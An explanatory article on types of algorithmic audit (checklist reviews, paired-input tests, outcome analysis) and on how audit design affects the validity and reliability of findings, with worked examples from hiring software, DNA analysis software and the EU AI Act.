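# Types of algorithmic audit and how their design affects reliability

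## What an algorithmic audit is and what makes its findings trustworthy

An algorithmic audit is a systematic examination of an automated system, or of the organisation that runs it, against a stated expectation. The system might rank job applicants, set credit limits, interpret DNA samples for a court or recommend posts on a social media platform. The expectation might come from a statute, a technical standard or the vendor's own sales material. For example, an employer that buys software to sort CVs could ask an auditor whether it advances men and women at similar rates. A data protection regulator could ask the same employer whether it assessed the risks to applicants before using the software. Both would be audits, although the first would mainly examine the software's scores and the second the employer's policies.

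Without an expectation to judge a system against, an auditor can describe the system but has no grounds for passing or failing it. This is a problem in practice because many kinds of algorithm still lack agreed standards. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, warned that an audit without such standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

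The word "audit" also has narrower uses. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as an independent assessment aimed at accountability, though it still counts work by a unit inside the company that built the system. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, interviewed in *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), describes auditors as working "without direct access to the internals of that system". *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits and included only empirical studies of systems in public use, which excluded research into how a company had developed its algorithm. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found that the term has no settled meaning. The wide definition is more useful for comparing forms of audit, because a definition limited to outside testing would exclude document review and code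 inspection before their value had been assessed.

### Who audits, what they examine, how and when

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, sorts audits by who carries them out, what they cover, and how and when they are done. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third parties it does not hire. These third parties include regulators and journalists, whose powers differ considerably. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can demand data and code from a business and compel people to attend interviews. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* had to create 100 automated accounts and let them watch videos to learn what TikTok's algorithm would recommend. It therefore helps to distinguish four kinds of auditor: the developer, a hired firm, an uninvited outsider and an authority.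 The developer knows the most about the system but has the hardest time being believed. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

An auditor may examine an organisation, a model or a product in use, and a finding about one may not apply to the others. For example, a hiring model might give equally qualified men and women equal scores, but the product built around it might show recruiters only the first twenty names, and the recruiters might skip anyone with a gap in their employment. An auditor who tested only the model would miss both problems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as enough to judge the whole. They want auditors of leading AI developers to examine the company itself, including its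 security practices and how it makes decisions about safety.

As for how, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum divided audits into three types:

- In a governance audit, the auditor checks policies, procedures and documentation, for instance whether a person reviews the system's recommendations or merely waves them through.
- In an empirical audit, the auditor measures what the system does from its inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, by comparing its predictions with what happened over the following two years.
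- In a technical audit, the auditor looks at the data, the source code and the goal that the developers set the system to optimise.

An empirical audit can reveal a problem but does not usually explain it. The regulators suggested using an empirical audit as a first step before a technical audit.

The type of audit depends partly on how much access the auditor has to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal computations. Cen and Alur compare this to car inspection, where one inspector is only allowed to crash-test the car and another is also allowed to take it apart and examine every component. Some forms of access fall in between, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers before it outputs one. People disagree about how much access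 auditors should have.

The timing of an audit matters because software changes. An auditor can test a system before release, including on extreme cases that have not yet arisen, or study what it did after release. Either way, the finding describes the system on a certain date. Some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, and earlier performance figures may no longer be accurate after retraining. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion about a leading AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

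The table classifies five common forms of audit using the UK regulators' categories. Technical inspection has no row of its own because it largely depends on what the auditor can access and can strengthen several of these forms.

| Form | Type in the 2022 division | Evidence used | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist review | Governance | Documents, controls and procedures | Has the organisation done what the list requires? |
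| Paired test | Empirical | Outputs for inputs alike in all but one attribute | Does changing that attribute change the output? |
| Outcome analysis | Empirical | Records of decisions about real people | Do some groups fare worse than others in practice? |
| Simulated-user audit | Empirical | What a platform shows to automated accounts | What does the platform show a user who behaves in this way? |
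| Supervisory examination | Any of the three | Whatever the authority can lawfully demand, including code and interviews | Does the organisation comply, and has it corrected earlier faults? |

### From a number to a conclusion

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and that screening software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A common summary is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The men's rate is 0.5 and the women's is 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that the selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The ratio in this example is exactly at the threshold, and it would have been 0.78 if the software had advanced one fewer woman.

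The rule's official standing is uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. The ratio would still be a convenient summary even if the threshold lost its official backing.

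An auditor's conclusion from a ratio of 0.8 is valid to the degree that the audit's evidence supports it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test that produced it. For example, the same two selection rates may be excellent evidence that women advanced less often at this employer but poor evidence that the software discriminates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts a long-established division of validity into types for experiments with AI, and three of those types apply directly to audits.

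Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Auditors mostly care about things they can't observe directly, such as discrimination or suitability for a job, so they have to infer them from something they can measure. The impact ratio is based on who advanced, not on who was qualified. If the women in the example were better qualified on average than the men, a ratio of 1.0 would conceal unfair treatment, while if they had less relevant experience, a ratio of 0.8 might not reflect any unfair treatment. A measure can also be too narrow. For example, a ratio comparing men and women will miss a tool's tendency to mark down older applicants.

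*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a poor measure used in US health care. Hospitals used models to pick out the patients who would gain most from extra care, and the models treated expected cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients with the same needs as white patients had incurred lower costs because they had less access to care. In one model, only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black. An auditor who had checked how accurately that model predicted costs could have rated it highly.

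Fairness poses a further difficulty because people define it differently. Cen and Alur describe two common definitions. Statistical parity requires that the selection rates of two groups differ by no more than a fixed margin. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar results, so the difference between two applicants' scores may not exceed a constant times the difference between the applicants. Software can satisfy one definition and fail the other whenever the groups that apply differ in their qualifications. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes look mathematical but are about values, so better measurement will not end them.

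An audit has internal validity if it correctly identifies the cause of its results. Suppose the share of women among an employer's interviewees falls in the month after it installs screening software, but in that same month the employer also moves its job advertisements to a website with mostly male readers. The fall alone doesn't show that the software was responsible, because the change in advertising could have produced the same figures. A subtler problem arises when the vendor updates the model halfway through the audit and the auditor unknowingly pools results from two different systems. Auditors usually guard against this by keeping the version fixed during the test.

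An audit finding has external validity if it holds in real use. An auditor might submit a thousand tidy, invented CVs for accounting posts and find nothing wrong, while the employer uses the tool to fill warehouse jobs from CVs that applicants photographed on their phones. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum considered it very hard for a technical audit to reproduce the exact conditions of deployment, and noted that only a test of every possible input would reveal every output. Likewise, a certificate for a tool in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

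### Would the finding come out the same again?

Reliability is the degree to which repeating an audit, or giving it to another auditor, yields the same finding. Jacobs and Wallach quote two questions from political science, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. They illustrate the first question with Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do not change that much in a year, so the measurement was probably at fault.

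Chance alone can make a finding unstable, as the hiring example shows. Suppose the software treats men and women alike and over the long run advances 45 per cent of each. In a batch of 100 people, the number who advance will vary around 45, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5 people. Because of this variation, called sampling error, about 15 per cent of audits of this size would produce an impact ratio below 0.8 for one sex or the other, even though the software treats both alike.

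The usual 95 per cent confidence interval around the observed ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with a severe disadvantage for women and also with none. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, the interval narrows to roughly 0.73 to 0.88. The auditor could then be fairly sure that there was a gap between the groups, but not whether the ratio was below the four-fifths line. If the true rates were exactly 50 and 40 per cent, two competent auditors with separate samples would disagree about half the time on whether the ratio was below 0.8.

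Auditors also differ in judgement. Bandy sorted audits by the kind of problem they had investigated, and asked a second reader to classify a random 12 of them independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect), was only 0.42. After they discussed the discrepancies and revised the categories, their kappa on another 12 was 1.0. The samples were small, but the improvement suggests that much of the disagreement came from loose definitions, which an audit standard could tighten.

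Hidden choices in the auditor's own software can also affect an audit's findings. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own audits of safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for language models. They found five ways in which details not visible in the published numbers could by themselves produce a conclusion. None of their results qualified as confirmatory under a six-point check. They studied two models and five benchmarks, too few to show how common these problems are.

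A measure that gives unstable results cannot be dependably right. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) applied this reasoning to Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer job applicants' personalities, and rejected both as valid instruments because their outputs were substantially unstable. But a stable measure can still be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows measurement theory in dividing error into random and systematic kinds. An auditor's result is the true value plus both errors, and repeating the measurement averages out only the random error. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites, where men exaggerate more than women do. Collecting more profiles gives a steadier average but does not remove the exaggeration.

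An audit can therefore be perfectly reliable but invalid. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the software might have discarded 20 of the women's applications as incomplete because it treated a career break as missing data. If the employer's file left out discarded applications, it would contain 80 women, of whom 40 advanced. That is 50 per cent, the same as for the men, so every auditor who received the file would calculate an impact ratio of 1.0. The ratio among everyone who applied would be 0.8. Agreement between auditors is weak evidence that a finding is correct when they share a source of error. COMPAS, for example, counts a new arrest as reoffending, and its scores would probably match those of other tools that do the same, regardless of how well arrests measure crime.

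### False assurance and false alarm

An audit can give false assurance, which is a favourable result for a system that has the fault the audit was meant to find, or a false alarm, which is an unfavourable result for a system without it. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule strictly would raise false alarms about the even-handed software that falls below 0.8 in 15 per cent of samples. The auditor could avoid most of them by reporting a problem only when the difference is statistically significant at the conventional 5 per cent level. But with 100 men and 100 women, and true rates of 50 and 40 per cent, an auditor using that test would miss the gap about seven times in ten.

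More data reduces both false findings of fault and missed faults. With the same data, a stricter threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and Cen and Alur compare the choice to a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes compliance reports a fault only when the evidence is strong enough to overturn that presumption, which gives the audited party a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Presuming non-compliance reverses the incentive, because the audited party then needs evidence to clear itself. Cen and Alur also point out that a significance test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it. A rule that demands a "statistically significant" audit, as New York City's bias audit law does, is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies what the auditor should presume. Readers can easily mistake a report that the auditor "found no significant difference" for proof of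 compliance, when it may only mean that too few people applied for the test to detect a difference.

False assurance from an audit can cause harm that the absence of an audit does not, because others rely on the result. Jin and colleagues studied five audits in which US forensic laboratories had tested DNA software before using it in criminal cases. All five could be read as complying with the relevant national standard. None limited the software's use in response to the errors it had made in testing, although the standard's developers had intended audits to do so. The study did not show that the software had misled a jury. Still, at least one US court has counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting such evidence, which may give compliance more weight than the testing deserves.

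### Why people disagree about the best form

Audits serve different purposes, which call for different evidence. A journalist or academic looking for unknown harms can tolerate some false alarms, since further work can rule them out. An employer that has to show legal compliance wants a defined calculation it can repeat every year at a predictable price. In certification, the main concern is false assurance, because buyers rely on the certificate without seeing the evidence. Enforcement requires findings that can withstand a challenge from the audited party, so the auditor needs good evidence of cause and usually the power to demand records. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes verifying that a system meets known expectations from probing it "without constraint on the scope of inquiry".

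These differences surface whenever governments consider making audits compulsory. *AI System Evaluations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records that some respondents to its request for comments were frustrated with decades of self-regulation, while others expected audits to become box-ticking. Both groups could be right about the audits they had in mind. A test showing that a tool ranked one invented applicant below an otherwise identical rival may be enough for a reporter to start asking questions. A certifier would need much more evidence, because they have to vouch for how the tool will treat next year's applicants.

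## The case for checking documents and controls against a list

A checklist review examines an organisation's documents, procedures and controls, which are arrangements for preventing or catching faults, such as a rule that a manager must approve each new version of the software. A certifier can use one to check whether the vendor of a hiring tool has made someone responsible for monitoring it and whether that person has the power to stop a bad update. These safeguards matter because the certifier can't test the tool on people who have not applied yet.

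Supporters argue that these reviews find faults that a system's outputs do not show. Suppose a CV-ranking tool advances men and women at the same rate today, but nobody at the vendor rechecks the rates after each monthly retraining. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss this, but one who asked for the monitoring records would find that there were none. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, compare such systems to a power plant that runs consistently while polluting its surroundings.

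A document review can also take place before anyone uses the system. By the time an outcome analysis has enough data, the tool has already rejected some applicants. Design documents and risk assessments can exist much earlier, when changing or abandoning a product costs less.

Many organisations rely on dozens or hundreds of algorithms, as Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. A fixed set of criteria lets auditors review all of them in the same way and lets readers compare the results.

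Supporters of this approach can point to financial auditing as a working model. Investors can't inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on an accountant who examines the records against published standards and gives an opinion. Auditors also had to adapt to computers. According to Raji and colleagues, when companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". After a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine the systems directly. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Financial auditors have agreed standards, formal training and a long history of independence rules, and AI auditors still lack most of these.

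### One review from start to finish

Lam and colleagues call their method a criterion audit. An outside auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard, using criteria that anyone can read. Their worked example is New York City's bias audit law, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Lam and colleagues all worked for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest in their wider use.

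The auditor starts with a list of criteria. The list for the New York law has 14, with eight on the statistical analysis, three on governance and three on risk assessment. The law requires only the statistics. Lam and colleagues added the other six because they doubt that anyone can rely on an impact ratio without knowing who was responsible for it and which risks they had considered. Each criterion has to be something an auditor can verify or observe, such as "the vendor has a party accountable for bias risks" rather than "the vendor takes bias seriously".

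Next, the auditor learns how the tool works through a questionnaire or interviews, and the vendor submits its evidence. Evidence for the governance criteria might include a risk committee's charter and a description of its duties. For the statistics, the vendor has to explain why its dataset is appropriate, which settings customers can change and what counts as a positive outcome, such as an interview or a job offer. A tool with an impact ratio below 0.8 does not automatically fail, but the vendor has to justify the ratio. The auditor then forms a preliminary opinion and can ask for more documents.

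The auditor must also check that the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching the vendor's staff rerun a calculation. Lam and colleagues do not specify how many records to check, and a small sample can miss lapses. Suppose recruiters must record a reason for every rejection but failed to do so in 5 per cent of several thousand cases. An auditor who checked 25 cases at random would have a 28 per cent chance of finding no lapses (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). The auditor would have to check 59 cases to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

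After verification, the auditor reaches a final opinion and publishes a report on whether the tool met each criterion and passed overall. The vendor may see a draft to correct factual errors. The tool then receives a certificate recording the result.

In this procedure, the vendor does all the testing and the auditor judges its quality, an approach Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. They argue that it is efficient and that auditors are more impartial about tests they did not run themselves, but they concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

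### An audit from inside the company

The internal audit that Raji and colleagues propose is broader. Most of the authors worked at Google, and they designed it for a company's own staff to carry out before launch, using the company's declared principles as the standard. One of their two examples is an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The audit has five stages:

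1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the product is for and whom it might harm, with little or no contact with the system itself.
2. **Mapping.** They interview the people building it, record who contributes what, and begin listing the ways it could fail and the consequences. For the photo booth, they note that it could exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling.
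3. **Artifact collection.** They gather documents about the data and the model, and can sometimes require the product team to write any that are missing. The smile detector's documents show that about 78 per cent of the people in its image dataset were 45 or younger.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan to reduce the risks, or recommend abandoning the product.

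In a criterion audit, the auditor answers a question fixed in advance and gives a pass or fail that outsiders can use. The internal audit is more of a search for problems, and it mainly produces a plan for fixing them. The two can work together, since an external auditor can use the internal team's documents as evidence. Both of Raji and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, so they show how the internal audit would run but not how many faults it would catch.

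### Whether a control exists, is well designed and works

Suppose an employer's policy requires a recruiter to review every application its software rejects. An auditor can confirm that this control exists by reading the policy and asking recruiters whether they know about it.

A control is well designed only if it could catch a mistake when everyone follows it. For example, a recruiter who reviews rejections made by hiring software could not catch a mistake if they saw only the software's score and not the CV. A recruiter who had the CV but no authority to reverse a rejection could not help the applicant either.

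The auditor needs evidence from the control's operation to find out whether it works. The logs might show that recruiters opened every rejected application and reversed none of the decisions, but this could mean either that the software made no mistakes or that the recruiters clicked through without reading. The auditor could ask experienced recruiters to read a random sample of the rejected CVs without seeing the software's decision. If they would have interviewed many of those applicants, the control is failing.

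Lam and colleagues' governance criteria provide partial evidence that a vendor's oversight works. They require the vendor to have an accountable party that has clear duties, has influence over product changes and has carried out its duties. But a committee could meet every month, keep careful minutes and still approve every biased update. It would meet the criteria because they don't require the duties to achieve their purpose.

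A system can also satisfy every item on a list and still fail because of how its parts fit together. Suppose a vendor has tested its ranking model on complete CVs, the employer has tested the program that extracts text from uploaded files, and the recruiters have finished their training. An auditor ticks all three items, but nobody was responsible for testing the extraction program and the ranking model together. In use, the extraction program loses the dates from CVs with two columns, and the ranking model treats the missing dates as a lack of experience.

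*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on auditing how the parts of AI systems interact. It begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors. Aviation already had mandatory audits for this kind of fault, so having the right item on the list does not guarantee that an audit will catch the fault. AI auditors have less experience to draw on, since about two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one.

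### How five DNA software audits could comply

The forensic study by Jin and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence here of how the wording of a list affects an audit. It examines ASB 018, a standard that the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board published in 2020 for probabilistic genotyping software, which weighs DNA evidence when a sample may contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if an unknown person did. An analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably.

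Jin and colleagues collected five reports, more than 280 pages in total, in which laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland had tested versions of the program STRmix. They extracted each action that laboratories "shall" take under the standard and searched each report for a passage that could satisfy it. When a requirement was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading. They then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared those aims with what the laboratories had done.

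The reports complied with the standard on this reading, but they fell short of its aims at each of the five stages the researchers examined, from choosing what to test to communicating the results. Any report would meet two of the 16 requirements the researchers list, as they read them, and a laboratory could meet three more just by doing a study and writing it up. Several others depended on vague words.

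| Wording in ASB 018 | What could count as compliance | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and three other measures | Reporting results without stating what would be acceptable | Judging results against limits set in advance |
| "Consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors | Showing that the likelihood ratio rises or falls | Learning how wrong estimates affect the software's errors |
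| Perform "sufficient" studies | Testing as few as two samples | Measuring performance dependably |
| Demonstrate potential "limitations" | Claiming that the test samples suited the intended use | Setting boundaries on which samples the laboratory will analyse |

These gaps had practical consequences. In their main tests, the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst working on a real case would not know. In one of the New York studies, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed as expected, although it had not stated what error rate would be too high. It used a single four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave similar answers, whereas New York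 used eight samples. The standard was also unclear about who had to do the testing, and the Colorado report indicates that one of the software's developers supplied the summary and data.

Because the study uses a permissive reading of the standard, it shows what the wording allows, and a strict accreditor might reject some of these reports. Only Maryland claimed that its report complied with ASB 018, and three of the five reports predate the standard. The sample is also small, since 91 US laboratories use STRmix. The older reports are still informative, because if a laboratory could meet the standard with work it had finished before the standard existed, the standard did not require it to improve.

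### Early trials of a third-party tool

There is little evidence on how well newer review tools work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of interview questions and a scoring grid for outside reviewers. The grid covers each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it through monitoring in use. At each stage, the reviewer grades the process and its outcome on a four-level scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading".

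The researchers tried the tool on two systems. They interviewed four people at a large private firm about software for tagging business documents, and seven people involved in a public agency's project to allocate housing assistance. The firm had not properly consulted the employees who were supposed to use the tagging software, and it never deployed it. One of the software's designers described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a staff member who was meant to use the model wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. A test of either model's outputs would probably have missed these problems.

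However, the firm had already shut down the tagging project, so the interviewees knew it had failed when they explained what went wrong. Finding the same faults in advance would be harder. The researchers also collected no data on outcomes such as model performance, which left half of the grid largely untested. They describe their evidence as exploratory.

Six experts who heard a short presentation of the tool generally thought it would be usable. Some warned that reviewers might make inconsistent judgements. New York's state comptroller found this problem even with a short legal list, after rechecking companies that the city had already reviewed. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

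### Conformity assessment and ISO/IEC 42001

The EU's AI Act will make a form of checklist review compulsory for many systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the Act's high-risk uses. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as those for risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. Providers of hiring software do this themselves by checking their quality management system and technical documentation, then sign a declaration that the system complies. An outside body may need to assess some other systems, including certain biometric ones.

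These duties do not apply yet, so a vendor of CV-sorting software can prepare for a conformity assessment but is not yet legally required to pass one. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act are already in force. The EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

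One reason for the delay is that the list is unfinished. The Act presumes that a system complies with its requirements if the system conforms to the corresponding harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Davis and colleagues add that the Act offers little guidance on how to carry out the audits it requires. Raposo, who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, describes the amendment as "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that it mainly bought time.

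Organisations can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review how well these arrangements work. Kim and colleagues class it as guidance mainly for internal use, but a company can also hire a certification body to check its compliance. The certificate covers the company's management system, so it does not show that a particular CV-ranking tool treats applicants fairly. It also does not bring the presumption of compliance under the AI Act, which only harmonised standards can give.

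### Can better criteria prevent box-ticking?

Critics say that checklist reviews reward organisations for producing paperwork. Supporters blame bad lists and reply that better criteria and stricter tests of evidence would fix the problem. Raji and colleagues suggest avoiding yes/no questions and asking engineers to describe how they assess risks. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum work required and any preliminary steps. ASB 018 could, for example, require each laboratory to state which kinds of sample it intends to analyse, set its acceptable error rates before testing and measure errors using its own analysts' estimates.

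The reply is right about much of what went wrong in the DNA audits. A laboratory could not meet those requirements just by discussing the issue, and an outsider could check whether it had met them. Each laboratory could set its own limit on its error rate and would then have to justify it, so the improvement would not require the same rate for every laboratory.

Rewriting the list is hard, though. Lam and colleagues warn that very specific rules do not suit every system and can turn an audit into "a checklisting exercise", while broad ones are too easy to satisfy. Organisations that must follow a standard also tend to prefer wording that fits what they already do. Jin and colleagues therefore want other groups, such as defence lawyers, to help write forensic standards. Even a well-written list covers only the faults its writers thought of, which is a serious weakness when a product combines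 parts in a new way.

Supporters tend to understate how much work it takes to improve these reviews. The most useful repairs replace a question about documents with a measurement, which brings back some of the testing the review was supposed to make unnecessary. Reading a laboratory's report to see whether it considered analysts' mistakes is quick, but measuring those mistakes takes analysts, DNA samples of known composition and many runs of the software, so the review loses much of its advantage of scale. An organisation with hundreds of algorithms could still sensibly use the quicker document review to find missing controls and decide which systems to test first.

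## The case for testing with matched pairs of inputs

After a document review has shown which systems to test first, the auditor can run a paired test, such as submitting the same application twice under different names. If hiring software advances a CV headed "Greg" and rejects the same CV headed "Jamal", the applicants' experience can't explain the difference, because it is identical. As long as the software produces consistent results for the same input, the name must be the cause.

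An auditor can't establish this from an impact ratio for real applicants, because they can adjust only for the differences between groups that they know about. The two versions in a pair share every other characteristic, including ones the auditor never thought of.

A paired test also requires little cooperation from the audited party. An outsider can apply through an employer's website without seeing the code or any records of past decisions. An auditor who keeps the pairs can submit them again after every update, which is useful when the vendor retrains its model each month.

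### From housing tests to fictitious applicants

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document racial discrimination before civil rights laws prohibited it. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers acted as home seekers. These audits found discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

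Researchers could match live testers on age and appearance, but not on everything a landlord or employer might notice. The way testers behaved could also affect the result. In one prominent set of job audits, trainers told the testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman warned that testers might then unconsciously act in ways that produced the expected result, as Neumark (2012) recounts in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

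Written applications avoid this problem. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers applications from fictitious people and vary a detail such as the name. In the best-known example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, usually sending four CVs to each. According to Neumark's figures, employers called back 9.7 per cent of applicants with white-sounding names, about 3 percentage points above the rate for applicants with Black-sounding names.

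In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used the same idea to compare companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large US employers. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, in different counties, so that the result would reflect the company rather than one manager or branch. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, usually a day or two apart. In each pair, they randomly gave one application a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They also randomized the schools, work histories and CV layouts, because two identical CVs might have aroused suspicion. These differences average out over thousands of applications.

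Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. This gap of 2.1 points is almost certainly not due to chance, but the four-fifths rule would not have flagged it, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.92, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Companies varied widely around this average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5 per cent, or about one of the 23. Men and women had almost equal contact rates overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

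The racial gap varied little across the outside providers that ran companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubted that screening algorithms explained the differences between employers. Their experiment could not separate the software's effect from recruiters' decisions, because it measured the whole process up to first contact. To test the software alone, auditors have to submit the pairs to it directly.

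### Running the test on software

The auditor first chooses an attribute and something to signal it, usually a name if the attribute is race or sex. An auditor who doesn't check that the system detects the signal could mistake a weak signal for equal treatment. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked language models to state the race and sex of invented applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time.

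Next, the auditor builds the pairs and removes details that would contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and an interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced remarks such as mentions of a husband or wife.

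Listing order matters when a system compares applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five language models to rank candidates in groups of four. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, which was comparable to or larger than any effect of race or sex they measured. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could have reported this as racial bias, a mistake that randomising the order prevents.

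If the system scores one applicant at a time, the auditor submits each version in a fresh session so that the first can't influence the second, and keeps the model version and settings the same throughout. The auditor then compares the outputs within each pair.

The pairs also have to stay matched during the analysis. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of applications, the results seemed to change by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They then noticed that the Black and white names in that subset were on different applications. When they compared matching applications, the change shrank to 0.01 points.

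### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

An auditor might submit 1,000 pairs of CVs to software that advances or rejects each CV. Each pair contains two versions of the same CV, one with a white-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name.

| | B advanced | B rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A advanced | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| A rejected | 40 | 600 | 640 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The software advances 36 per cent of the A versions and 34 per cent of the B versions, a gap of 2 points. Both versions had the same result in 900 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the 100 split pairs: (60 − 40) ÷ 1,000 = 0.02.

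The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of pairs to another, also depends on the split pairs:

√(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point.

An auditor who ignored the pairing would treat the data as two separate groups of 1,000 applicants and get a much larger figure:

√(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,000 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points.

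The 2-point gap would then look like noise. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because strong CVs tend to succeed and weak ones tend to fail under either name, so differences in quality cancel out. Without pairing, the auditor would need about four and a half times as many applications for the same precision.

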